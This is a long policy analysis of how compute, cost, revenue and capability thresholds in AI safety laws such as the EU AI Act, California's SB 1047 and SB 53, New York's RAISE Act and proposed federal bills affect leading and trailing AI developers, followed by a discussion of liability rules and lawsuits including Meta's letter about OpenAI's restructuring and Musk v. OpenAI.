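In August 2024, Musk wrote that California should probably pass SB 1047, a safety bill for AI models that took very large amounts of computing power to train. His company xAI was behind OpenAI, but it had just started up a data centre big enough to bring its own next model under the bill, so the bill could have burdened xAI as well as the leader. A threshold's effect on competition depends on what it measures and how soon trailing firms reach it.

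### What each kind of threshold catches

Most of these laws count the arithmetic operations a developer performs to train a model. For language models, a common approximation is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens (fragments of words), so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, but less than half of the 10²⁶ that American legislators usually choose. California's current law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, also counts the computation used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

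Unlike a computation threshold, a cost threshold can exempt a developer that trains later, because computing gets cheaper. Suppose a developer rents chips for $2 an hour, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training with 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. If prices fall by 30%, a competitor could do the same training run a year later for $97 million. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, so it would have covered the first developer but not the second.

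California and New York count the revenue of affiliated companies toward their $500 million thresholds, so an AI company can be covered because of its other businesses. When xAI merged with the social network X in 2025, X's advertising sales took xAI well past the threshold. But a wealthy laboratory with nothing to sell stays below it. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was last reported to be worth $32 billion and had published almost nothing about its work.

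Capability is the measure closest to what legislators worry about, but nobody can measure it until the model exists, and the result depends on the choice of tests. The first version of SB 1047 would also have covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. As training methods improved, that clause would have covered trailing firms that matched the leaders with less computing power, but legislators removed it. The EU has a weaker version, which lets the European Commission designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

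### Four laws compared

Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use, so the last two columns of the table rest partly on outside estimates.

| Law | Status | Threshold | Covered when written | Covered in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Agreed December 2023, duties began August 2025 | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | OpenAI and probably Google | Also Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI, Mistral and probably some Chinese developers |
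| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | No released model, but probably the next ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI | Would probably cover all five |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | OpenAI, xAI and probably Google and Anthropic | The same four and probably Meta |
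| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, once it takes effect |

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses a systemic risk, though the developer can try to rebut this. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly to document how they built them.

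SB 1047 was stricter than the American laws that followed. It required a written safety protocol, the ability to shut a model down and, according to LegiPlex's summary, a yearly independent audit. It also made developers liable for some kinds of catastrophic harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047 also placed duties on auditors and companies that supply computing power, whereas SB 53 and RAISE bind only developers.

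California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and every covered developer must report on new models and serious incidents. The two laws differ on deadlines and penalties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California allows 15 days to report most incidents, and New York allows 72 hours. New York can fine a repeat offender up to $3 million per violation, while California's maximum is $1 million.

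New York's legislature first passed a tougher version of the act in June 2025. It based its threshold partly on training costs and also covered cheaper models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law.

### How trailing firms reach the threshold

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used for leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If every developer's budget grows at the same rate, the time between the leader and a trailing firm reaching a fixed threshold is

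months = 12 × ln(leader's computing power / trailing firm's) / ln(yearly growth factor)

If the computing power that firms use grows fourfold each year, a firm that uses half as much as the leader reaches the threshold six months after the leader does. A firm that uses a quarter as much reaches it 12 months after, and one that uses a tenth as much reaches it about 20 months after. A fixed threshold therefore gives a trailing firm a temporary exemption.

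OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was above Europe's threshold, having taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate. Meta's Llama 3.1 passed the threshold 16 months later, and so, by Epoch AI's estimate, did a model that the French company Mistral released the same week. Mistral had been below the threshold when negotiators agreed on it less than eight months earlier, in December 2023. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it.

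A trailing firm can also reach the threshold before the leader if it tries to catch up by spending more. At the speed assumed above, the 100,000 chips in xAI's new data centre could perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was one of the first models that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. If SB 1047 had become law, xAI would have been among the first companies with a model covered by it.

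The exemption can become permanent if regulators keep raising the threshold. If the threshold rises fourfold a year, as fast as budgets do, a firm with a quarter of the leader's computing power may never reach it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House of Representatives bill introduced in July, would have a Commerce Department official review the thresholds at least every two years, with the power to raise them but not lower them. The official would have to target developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, so the increases need not follow the leader's budget. But the official could not extend the rules to a dangerous model below the original threshold. The Canary Institute wants the compute threshold to fall over time.

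### The safety case and its limits

Thresholds have a sound basis in safety, because models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or it escapes control. Developers can also easily estimate computing power before training begins, so they know in advance which duties will apply. With a threshold, students and small companies don't have to hire auditors for models that could not cause a catastrophe. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defending the bill because "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

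Governor Gavin Newsom made the main objection to such thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". Models that design proteins or DNA are the usual example, because they need far less training than a chatbot. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed this by setting a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data, one-thousandth of its general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

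Newsom's argument against SB 1047 was a reason for a broader bill, whereas most of the companies that asked him for a veto wanted a narrower law or none. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶-operation threshold. His objection was reasonable, but it doesn't explain why he signed one bill and vetoed the other. SB 1047's stricter duties and liability provisions are a likelier explanation.

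More efficient training is a more serious problem for compute thresholds. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁵ in about two years. An early example is V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, which performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o on many tests. By the formula above, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

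LawAI, a legal research group, describes two more ways dangerous models might stay below the threshold. A developer can distil a stronger model into a smaller one, or let a finished model compute for longer on each question to get better answers. In both cases, training compute understates what the model can do. Distillation could also let a trailing firm catch up without using enough training compute to fall under the law.

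In 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler proposed a sensible compromise, in which computing power would determine which models get a closer look and the findings would determine the precautions. The EU's power to designate smaller models serves a similar purpose. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the developer Cohere, argued the same year that the link between computing power and risk was too unstable for a fixed threshold. Cohere was small enough to gain from high thresholds, so her criticism did not obviously serve her employer.

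### Federal drafts in the United States

Congress has not passed a law of this kind, but its members have proposed several. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before sale.

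In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It used the 10²⁶ threshold but, unlike the state laws, also exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have faced independent audits every six months, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act proposing federal preemption* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that would face audits, a list that includes one trailing firm.

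Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The act has three levels of duties, and each level adds to the one below it.

| Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Any | Any | Report on new models and serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit |
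| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed organisation for continuous assessment |

The Canary Institute estimates that about five companies would be in the top level. Affiliates' revenue counts here too, so SpaceXAI would meet the revenue test through SpaceX, whatever its models earned. The bill only partly closes the Ilya loophole. A laboratory that spent $20 billion but sold nothing would have to report incidents but would not have to be audited, because both higher levels require revenue.

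The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model at any of the three levels on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. A suspension would slow a leading firm more than any reporting duty, but the Secretary could order one only when there was evidence of danger. But only the assessors of very large developers would have to report such a risk to the Secretary, so a dangerous model from a smaller trailing firm would be easier to miss.

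In June, Anthropic published its own proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which sets the compute threshold at 10²⁵ operations and adds a second test. A company meets that test if it has more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A company that had spent $2 billion on a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under Anthropic's rules but outside the FRONTIER Act. The proposal would probably cover the five companies above and a few more, such as Alibaba, if they offered their models in the United States.

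The lower threshold covers more of the firms that trail Anthropic. In the earlier two-firm example, a leader facing a targeted rule gained when legislators extended it to the trailing firm, so the lower threshold suits Anthropic commercially. It also addresses the efficiency problem, and someone who cared only about safety might well choose the same number.

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Outside evaluators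 would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they evaluated could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

Anthropic said the bill represented its June proposals, which implies similar coverage. But the power to block models looks narrower. In June the company wanted the government to be able to block or deter models that posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", and listed automated AI research among the four risks the rules should address. The October test requires an imminent risk and omits automated research. The omission may be innocent, since Anthropic had described automated research as making the other dangers worse. Still, a leading developer has the most to lose from a broad power to halt releases.

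The draft would also override, or preempt, some state laws. Anthropic had written in June that Congress should not preempt state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. If the October test is weaker in practice, the draft does not meet that condition.

Congress has since moved towards stricter proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three rival bills as of 4 December, none of which would preempt stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow the government's testing centre to limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Its sponsors would have to decide whether this limit applies to every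 developer or only the most advanced.

Outsiders can read these bills and work out whom they favour, but the White House's own system is harder to assess. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary" framework for "covered frontier models" in August but did not publish it. Companies near an unpublished threshold have a strong incentive to lobby over it privately.

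### Whether support followed coverage

Whether a company has to obey one of these laws has been a poor guide to its position on it. If that were all companies considered, covered firms would oppose the laws and exempt firms would support them or stay out of the debate.

| Law | Company | Covered at the time? | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | OpenAI | Yes | Lobbied for lighter duties |
| EU AI Act | Mistral, Aleph Alpha | No | Against binding rules for general-purpose models |
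| SB 1047 | Anthropic | Probably its next model | For, after amendments |
| SB 1047 | xAI | Probably its next model | For |
| SB 1047 | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Probably their next models | Against |
| SB 1047 | Many startups | No | Against |
| SB 53 | Anthropic | Probably | For |
| SB 53 | OpenAI | Yes | Asked for other ways to comply |
| RAISE Act, when signed | OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes, or probably | For, while preferring a federal law |

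Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha are the clearest exceptions to the pattern of trailing firms wanting rules for the leaders. In November 2023, when both were well behind OpenAI, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for AI models and proposed codes of conduct instead, after lobbying by the two companies. The companies argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, such as hiring or medicine, rather than the underlying technology. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it at the time, was one of the most prominent critics of the planned rules. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, accused Mistral of defending its business instead of the public interest.

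A rule aimed only at OpenAI would have helped Mistral, but Mistral could not count on getting one. The European Parliament had voted for duties on every developer of foundation models, and negotiators did not settle on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training compute until December 2023. Mistral also expected to grow, and it soon passed the threshold. Its opposition is therefore consistent with expecting the rules to apply to it. Aleph Alpha never became a leading developer of large models, and in 2024 it shifted towards helping companies and governments use AI.

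The final law was a compromise that kept binding duties for the largest models and exempted smaller open-weight ones from some of the paperwork. In July 2025, Mistral's chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to postpone parts of the act for two years, but Mistral also signed the code of practice that explains how to comply, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation, while Meta refused to sign. All six companies were probably above the threshold by then, so the threshold cannot explain why they chose differently.

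SB 1047 is a better test because five developers were in nearly the same position, yet two supported the bill and three opposed it. Being behind doesn't explain the split, since xAI and Meta both trailed OpenAI and took opposite sides. Google and Meta, which had large parent companies, opposed the bill, but OpenAI also opposed it and had no such parent.

The companies also gave different reasons. OpenAI wrote that Congress should regulate such risks and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Meta objected that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models, because they could be held responsible for what other people did with them. This was a problem for Meta, which had built its AI strategy on open models. Many exempt startups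 relied on open models, and some feared reaching the threshold later, so they also had a commercial reason to oppose the bill.

Anthropic, which the bill would bind, initially asked for major changes. It wanted the state to penalise companies only after a catastrophe or when one was imminent, and it opposed the creation of a new regulator. Anthropic supported the bill only after legislators adopted many of its suggestions, which made the bill easier to obey. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

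Musk called his support for the bill "a tough call." The tests and paperwork it required would probably have cost xAI and OpenAI about the same, and in the earlier two-firm model, a trailing firm loses from a rule that adds the same cost to both. Musk could still have expected to gain if the liability clause fell harder on OpenAI, which had many more users, and he was suing OpenAI at the time. But he had called for AI regulation since long before he founded xAI, and by his own account for more than 20 years. His support for this bill is weak evidence that he wanted a rule only for his rivals.

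xAI has been less friendly to a law without a threshold. In December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers of any size to publish a summary of their training data. xAI said the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. This is consistent with supporting safety rules, because AB 2013 has little to do with catastrophes, but it does suggest that Musk's company weighs what a rule would cost it.

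### What else explains the positions

Karpf's complaint that Anthropic seeks rules requiring what it already does fits SB 53. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks before the law required it, so the law added little to what they were already doing. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is therefore weaker evidence of sacrifice than its support for SB 1047, which would have added audits and liability.

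Amodei gives a different account of the same history in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that the dangers were too unclear in 2023 and 2024 to justify much more than disclosure, so Anthropic helped to pass SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315. He now compares AI models to aircraft and wants compulsory testing by outsiders. This account mostly fits Anthropic's conduct, although its support for SB 1047 shows that it had already accepted more than disclosure in 2024. He also simplifies the company's position on RAISE. In June 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the version that the legislature had passed was too broad and could put smaller companies at risk.

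OpenAI's position changed more. In 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or agreed to federal testing. By June 2026 it was proposing that Congress adopt the main provisions of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). By then OpenAI was already subject to California's law, which it had once resisted but, like Xcel in Colorado, had found tolerable. A single national version would spare it the cost of complying with 50 different laws and protect it from stricter states.

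The same interest in uniform rules may explain why rivals now agree so readily. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Altman, Nadella and Musk all praised Hassabis's plan for a national standards body, which would begin with voluntary reviews. Supporting a plan with no binding duties commits a company to little. The Great American AI Act proposed compulsory audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, supported the general effort but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime".

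Organisations that don't develop AI also have a stake in these laws. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, called the FRONTIER Act "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases, and particularly praised its auditing provisions. AVERI would be expected to welcome those provisions, but legislators can compare its claim with the bill's text, which requires assessors to show that they are independent of the industry.

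## Liability and lawsuits aimed at leading AI companies

Liability law usually has no size threshold, but it can exempt small firms in practice, because a court can't collect money that a firm doesn't have. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm that owns $500 million and could cause $10 billion of harm has only $500 million to lose, so it takes too little care. It also has little reason to buy insurance, since most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

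The legal standard partly determines how serious this is. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was, while under *negligence* it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

### One large accident

Suppose a leading firm has assets of $50 billion and a trailing firm has $500 million. Each sells an AI model with a 2% chance of causing one accident that does $10 billion of harm. Safety work costing $60 million would cut the chance to 0.5%. That would reduce the expected harm by $150 million, so both firms ought to do the work.

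Under strict liability, the leader does the $60 million of safety work because it reduces expected damages by $150 million. The trailing firm doesn't, because it would save only $7.5 million. The leader's total expected cost is $110 million, including a 0.5% chance of paying $10 billion. The trailing firm's is $10 million, even though its model is four times as likely to cause the accident.

Now suppose the standard is negligence, and a court would make any firm that skipped the work pay for the whole accident. The careful leader owes no damages, so its cost falls to $60 million. The trailing firm still skips the work, but a somewhat richer firm would do it. A firm does the work under negligence if it has more than $3 billion to lose, compared with $4 billion under strict liability. The threshold is lower because care removes all of a firm's liability under negligence but only part of it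 under strict liability. Shavell reached the same general result.

A legislator could instead require every developer to insure itself for the full $10 billion. If insurers can check the safety work and charge only for the expected damages, the premium is $50 million for a firm that does the work and $200 million for one that doesn't, so both firms do it.

| Rule | Leader's expected cost | Trailing firm's expected cost | Does the trailing firm do the safety work? |
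|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $110 million | $10 million | No |
| Negligence | $60 million | $10 million | No |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | $110 million | $110 million | Yes, if it stays in business |

If the leader has annual sales of $20 billion and the trailing firm $200 million, insurance and safety work together cost the leader 0.55% of its sales and the trailing firm 55%. The trailing firm would probably close. A leader that wanted to remove small competitors should therefore support compulsory insurance, and a poor trailing firm should support liability without it. But compulsory insurance is the only one of the three rules that stops the trailing firm from selling the more dangerous model.

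### When liability wins customers for the trailing firm

A heavy cost for the leader doesn't always benefit the trailing firm. In the example, the chance of an accident doesn't depend on how many customers each firm has, so liability is a fixed cost. As in the earlier two-firm model, a fixed cost doesn't bring the trailing firm any customers unless it forces the leader out of the market.

The result changes if each extra customer makes the accident more likely. The leader then considers $10 billion in possible damages when deciding whether to expand, while the trailing firm considers only $500 million. If both firms are equally careful, the trailing firm meets the two-to-one condition whenever it could pay for less than half of the harm, which here means it has less than $5 billion.

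Small, frequent accidents, by contrast, can cost a leader and a trailing firm the same amount per user. Suppose that each year one user in a million suffers an injury worth $2 million. A leader with 100 million users expects to pay $200 million a year, and a trailing firm with 5 million users expects to pay $10 million. The leader pays 20 times as much in total, but both firms pay $2 per user. A liability rule therefore hurts a trailing firm that can afford its damages, as any equal cost per unit would. The trailing firm gains only if the leader pays more than twice as much in damages per user, perhaps because lawyers prefer to sue richer companies.

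The largest trailing AI companies are wealthy, and Meta and SpaceX could pay more in damages than Anthropic, a leader. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) put OpenAI's value at about $852 billion in May. Shavell's argument applies more directly to startups and to rich companies that put a risky business in a subsidiary with few assets, since a parent company normally isn't liable for its subsidiary's debts.

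### Liability in SB 1047 and later bills

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If a violation caused injury or damage, the state's attorney general could have sued for damages and a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a later violation. For a model that cost $139 million to train, the maximum fines would have been about $14 million and $42 million.

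The fines would have been largest for whichever developer spent most on training. The bill would also have let courts hold affiliated companies jointly responsible if they had structured themselves to avoid liability, such as by using subsidiaries with few assets. Meta objected that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with open models. That objection therefore concerned a real financial cost to a company that could afford to pay.

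The laws that California and New York passed in 2025 give injured people no new right to damages. In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let victims and governments sue the developer of an AI system for bad design or inadequate warnings, as they can sue the maker of a defective car. It would apply to developers of any size, so trailing firms that could pay damages would have no obvious commercial reason to want it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead protect developers from lawsuits over the use of their products by professionals such as doctors, if the developers published certain information about their models and had not been reckless.

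The two leading developers disagreed over SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill that OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed. It would have protected a developer from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage, if the developer had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. The protection would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most startups would have remained liable.

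Both companies stood to gain from this protection, so commercial interest explains OpenAI's position better than Anthropic's. Anthropic's opposition is only modest evidence of sincerity, because it improved the company's reputation for caution, and the company would have given up little if the bill was unlikely to pass anyway.

### Whether existing liability is enough

Liability is supposed to make developers protect people who aren't their customers. Zuckerberg (2026) opposed a coordinated slowdown partly on the grounds that "labs face significant liability if their models cause harm" and so have a strong incentive to prevent it. Huamani reports that Huang went further and said "we don't need any new laws".

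American law in September 2026 partly supported Zuckerberg. A developer that carelessly causes an injury can owe damages under ordinary negligence law, even if no statute mentions AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The company settled in January 2026. A California law in force since that month bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously.

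But the Florida ruling was preliminary, and one trial court's view doesn't bind others. A victim must also prove that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, which is difficult when another person misused the model or modified a downloaded copy. In negligence cases, courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses, which are the main harm from many cyberattacks. A dangerous incident that injures nobody usually creates no claim.

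Shavell's problem also applies to rich companies if the harm is large enough. Suppose a $1 trillion disaster has a 0.2% chance of happening, and a leader with $50 billion could halve that chance. Society would gain $1 billion on average, but the leader's expected damages would fall by only $50 million, so it would spend no more than that on prevention. If a disaster destroyed the courts or killed the victims' families as well, liability would give no incentive.

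European law will become stricter on 9 December 2026, when EU countries must start applying a revised directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers will be strictly liable for injuries, property damage and lost data caused by defects. The directive exempts non-commercial open-source software. Claimants will still face the problems of proof and payment, although the directive makes proof easier in technically complex cases.

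Zuckerberg's claim is therefore reasonable for ordinary injuries but weak for the disasters the slowdown was meant to prevent. It also fits poorly with Meta's objection to SB 1047. If existing law already made developers pay for harm done with their open models, the bill's liability clause should have worried Meta much less.

### Meta's letter about OpenAI

Competitors can also use existing law against a leading company before anyone has been hurt. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. In 2024 it planned to end that control. On 12 December, Meta asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises the state's charities, to block the change.

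Meta argued that letting OpenAI become for-profit would teach startups to enjoy the advantages of nonprofit status until they were ready to make money, according to Reuters' *Meta urges California attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming for-profit* (2024). It predicted "seismic implications for Silicon Valley". Meta also said Musk, who was already suing OpenAI, was qualified to represent Californians' interests. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that the nonprofit would survive and receive full value for its stake.

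Meta trailed its competitor OpenAI, for which a block on restructuring would have been expensive. Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that by 2025 a $40 billion investment depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring that year. Meta's argument that other startups would copy OpenAI was also rather weak. Donations had paid for little of OpenAI's growth, since Musk gave $38 million and Microsoft invested $13 billion, so few startups would choose nonprofit status for the tax benefits.

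The complaint about charitable assets was stronger, and organisations that didn't compete with OpenAI made it too. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* quotes petitioners who accused OpenAI of letting those assets "be diverted for private profit". OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations contained "serious misconceptions".

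In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave its nonprofit in control. California Attorney General Bonta declined to oppose the new structure after OpenAI promised to prioritise safety, use charitable assets for their intended purpose and stay in California, according to MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025). The Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the agreement, made on 27 October. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, also decided not to object.

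In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, counted 20 concessions to the two states. It called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's mission. The most important concession requires directors of the for-profit company to put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests when deciding safety and security questions.

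Meta failed to get the plan blocked, and its letter may not have influenced the concessions. Delaware's attorney general began her review more than a year before it ended in October 2025, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), so she started before Meta wrote. The officials had a legal duty to examine the plan regardless of who complained.

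### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and registered xAI in March 2023. He sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024 and again in federal court that August. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by moving the nonprofit's staff and technology into a for-profit business with Microsoft's help. He wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit business and order repayment of up to $150 billion, according to WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

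OpenAI's lawyers called Musk's suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. In April 2026, Musk asked that any money awarded go to OpenAI's nonprofit instead of to him. That removed the most obvious personal benefit, but his AI company would still have gained if OpenAI had lost its chief executive and its means of raising money.

The evidence suggests Musk had mixed motives. In 2015, years before he owned a competing AI company, he told Altman that governance was "critical" and that he didn't want to fund something that went wrong, according to Law360. But in 2017 the founders argued about whether he would have sole control of a for-profit business. In February 2025 he led a $97 billion bid for control of OpenAI, though his lawyer said he didn't want to buy it if its nonprofit structure stayed the same.

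That bid damaged Musk's case with the California attorney general. He had asked for permission to sue on the state's behalf, as a relator. In April 2025 a deputy attorney general refused, writing that Musk seemed to want the charitable assets for his own use and that a relator normally "has no personal stake in the relief sought", according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). The office still continued its own review of OpenAI's plan, Tong reported.

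OpenAI also took legal action against its competitor, countersuing Musk in 2025. Three weeks before the trial, it asked California and Delaware to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

The trial began in April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, and he said he had realised only in late 2022 that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The jury's decision was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims.

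The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or whether Musk had "unclean hands", a defence OpenAI based on his efforts to hire its employees for a rival business. Musk said he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and would appeal. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the date was a question of fact.

The trial covered only three of Musk's dozens of claims and left OpenAI's counterclaims for later, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*. The remaining claims include antitrust ones. Swift (2026) observes in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* that these will be harder to prove because the trial produced a great deal of testimony about how competitive the AI industry is.

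### Whether courts filter out motive

Courts demand more evidence than legislatures do, so a company that sues a rival usually has to reveal more about itself than one that lobbies for a law. Musk had to testify under oath and face questions from OpenAI's lawyers. He admitted that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own, which was awkward for a trailing firm that was asking a court to dismantle the leader. The case also hurt OpenAI, because Brockman's private notes about making a billion dollars became public.

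Courts can also dismiss a weak claim before trial. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's suit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. xAI had already rewritten its complaint once and still hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI appealed the following month. OpenAI has asked the judge to make xAI pay $1 million towards its legal fees (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*). That sum is trivial for SpaceX, so it would do little to deter another suit.

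These procedures test a plaintiff's claims, not its motives. American competition law even protects petitioners who stand to gain. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railways could campaign for laws against truck companies even if the railways wanted to destroy them as competitors. It applied the same principle to the coal companies in *Pennington*, and later extended it to lawsuits. Since 1993, a suit has lost this protection only if no reasonable person could have expected it to succeed. A court considers the plaintiff's motive only after finding that this is so. The FDA's power to dismiss petitions is similarly limited, because the petition must also fail to raise a valid issue.

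A suit can therefore hurt a competitor even when it fails. The verdict came 27 months after Musk's first complaint, and OpenAI had to restructure and raise money during most of that time. A good claim can also fail for reasons unrelated to its merits, such as a missed deadline or, in Viasat's appeal, the wrong kind of injury.

Courts are also a poor place to decide whether AI is too dangerous. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly excluded evidence about safety and wouldn't let the computer scientist Stuart Russell use the word "extinction" in front of the jury. She noted the irony that Musk was building a for-profit company "in the exact space" he described as dangerous, but said the case was about a charitable trust. She was right to limit it to that, because AI's danger was irrelevant to whether Altman and Brockman had broken their obligations. A legislature can consider that danger directly, and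 can act before anyone is injured.

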